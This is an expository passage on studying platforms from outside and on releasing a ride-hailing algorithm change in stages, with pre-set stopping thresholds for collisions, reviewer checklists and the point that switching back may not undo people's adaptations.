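*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to study social media without a platform's help. Artificial feeds in a laboratory are easy to control but unlike real use. Simulations rest on assumptions that may be untestable. Browser extensions reach real users but can change only what those users see on their own screens. On Bluesky, an open platform, outsiders can build and run their own feeds, apps and moderation services, so a researcher can vary a working recommender for people who have agreed to use it.

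This solves the problem of access, but asking everyone for consent makes large experiments harder. Interference also remains, because users in different groups reply to and repost one another. People who choose an experimental feed on Bluesky may also react differently from people on Facebook. For prices and pay, outsiders mostly have to pool their records, as the British Uber drivers did, or persuade a regulator to order a test.

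### A procedure for releasing a change

An operator can combine these methods into five steps:

1. Write down how people should respond, and why.
2. Decide what would make you stop.
3. Start in a small area.
4. Compare the results with the prediction before expanding.
5. Keep a way back.

The ride-hailing company might predict that its new positioning will cut passengers' waits by 20 seconds, that fewer passengers will therefore cancel, and that total rides will rise by 2 per cent within eight weeks. Stating why rides should rise makes the prediction easier to test. If rides rise by 2 per cent but waits stay the same, the prediction was right by accident, and the extra rides may have come from a neighbouring district.

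The company should set its stopping thresholds before it sees results, when nobody is yet attached to the change. Suppose it expects 20 minor collisions in the first district over four weeks and worries that drivers hurrying to new positions could raise the number to 30. These counts vary by chance, so any threshold will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

| Stop when collisions reach | Chance of stopping if the change is harmless | Chance of stopping if collisions rise by half |
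|---|---|---|
| **30** | 2% | 52% |
| **26** | 11% | 79% |

The lower threshold is better here because injuries to other people from a missed danger are worse than the time the company loses to a needless pause. The company can check the running total every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm, since the total never goes down. The risk does increase if a test compares two groups afresh each day and stops the first time the difference looks significant, because each comparison is another opportunity for such a difference to appear by chance.

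Loss of choice needs its own threshold. The company could stop the launch if the positioning turns back on after drivers turn it off, or if the app starts passing those drivers over for nearby requests. It can measure this with the earlier tests of whether people are free to choose otherwise. Somebody who doesn't gain from the launch should have the authority to stop it, because a manager with a revenue target will be tempted to wait for another week of data.

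The first small test should cover one whole district rather than a few drivers everywhere, or interference will distort the results. Some problems appear only at scale, such as a shortcut that fills up once everybody knows about it, so the company needs a new prediction for each stage. It should also wait at each stage until the results stop drifting. How much to change the setting at each update is a separate decision, as with traffic signals.

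A reviewer who has to approve such a release, or judge it afterwards, should ask to see:

- the prediction and the thresholds, with proof of when the operator wrote them
- results for the people who did not get the change, including those outside the service, such as pedestrians
- how many people left or opted out, and whether the averages include them
- results week by week, so that any drift is visible
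- every test of the change, including the ones the operator abandoned
- evidence that the operator has tried switching back.

The fourth item matters most when the operator wants to end the test early. If the result is still changing in the fourth week, it is not yet an estimate of the long-run effect, even if its margin of error is small.

### Why switching back may not undo the change

People who adapted to a new setting don't automatically return to their old behavior when the old setting is restored. Google's method of measuring ads blindness depends on this, because the two groups still behave differently after both see the same ads again. Drivers who discovered a shortcut while a signal was badly timed will still know about it after the city corrects the timing. Riders who bought cars when a bus company cut its service are unlikely to sell them the week the buses return. Users who left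 because of too many ads may never learn that the extra ads are gone.

An operator should therefore treat going back to the old setting as another change, with its own prediction. If there is no danger in waiting, it can first restore the old setting in a random half of the areas and compare them with areas that never had the new one. Any remaining difference is what people have learned, and the operator can watch how quickly it fades. If people are getting hurt, it should switch back everywhere at once and accept that it will learn less. If it expects lasting effects, such as lost customers or new habits, it has good reason to keep the first stage smaller and shorter than it would on statistical grounds alone.
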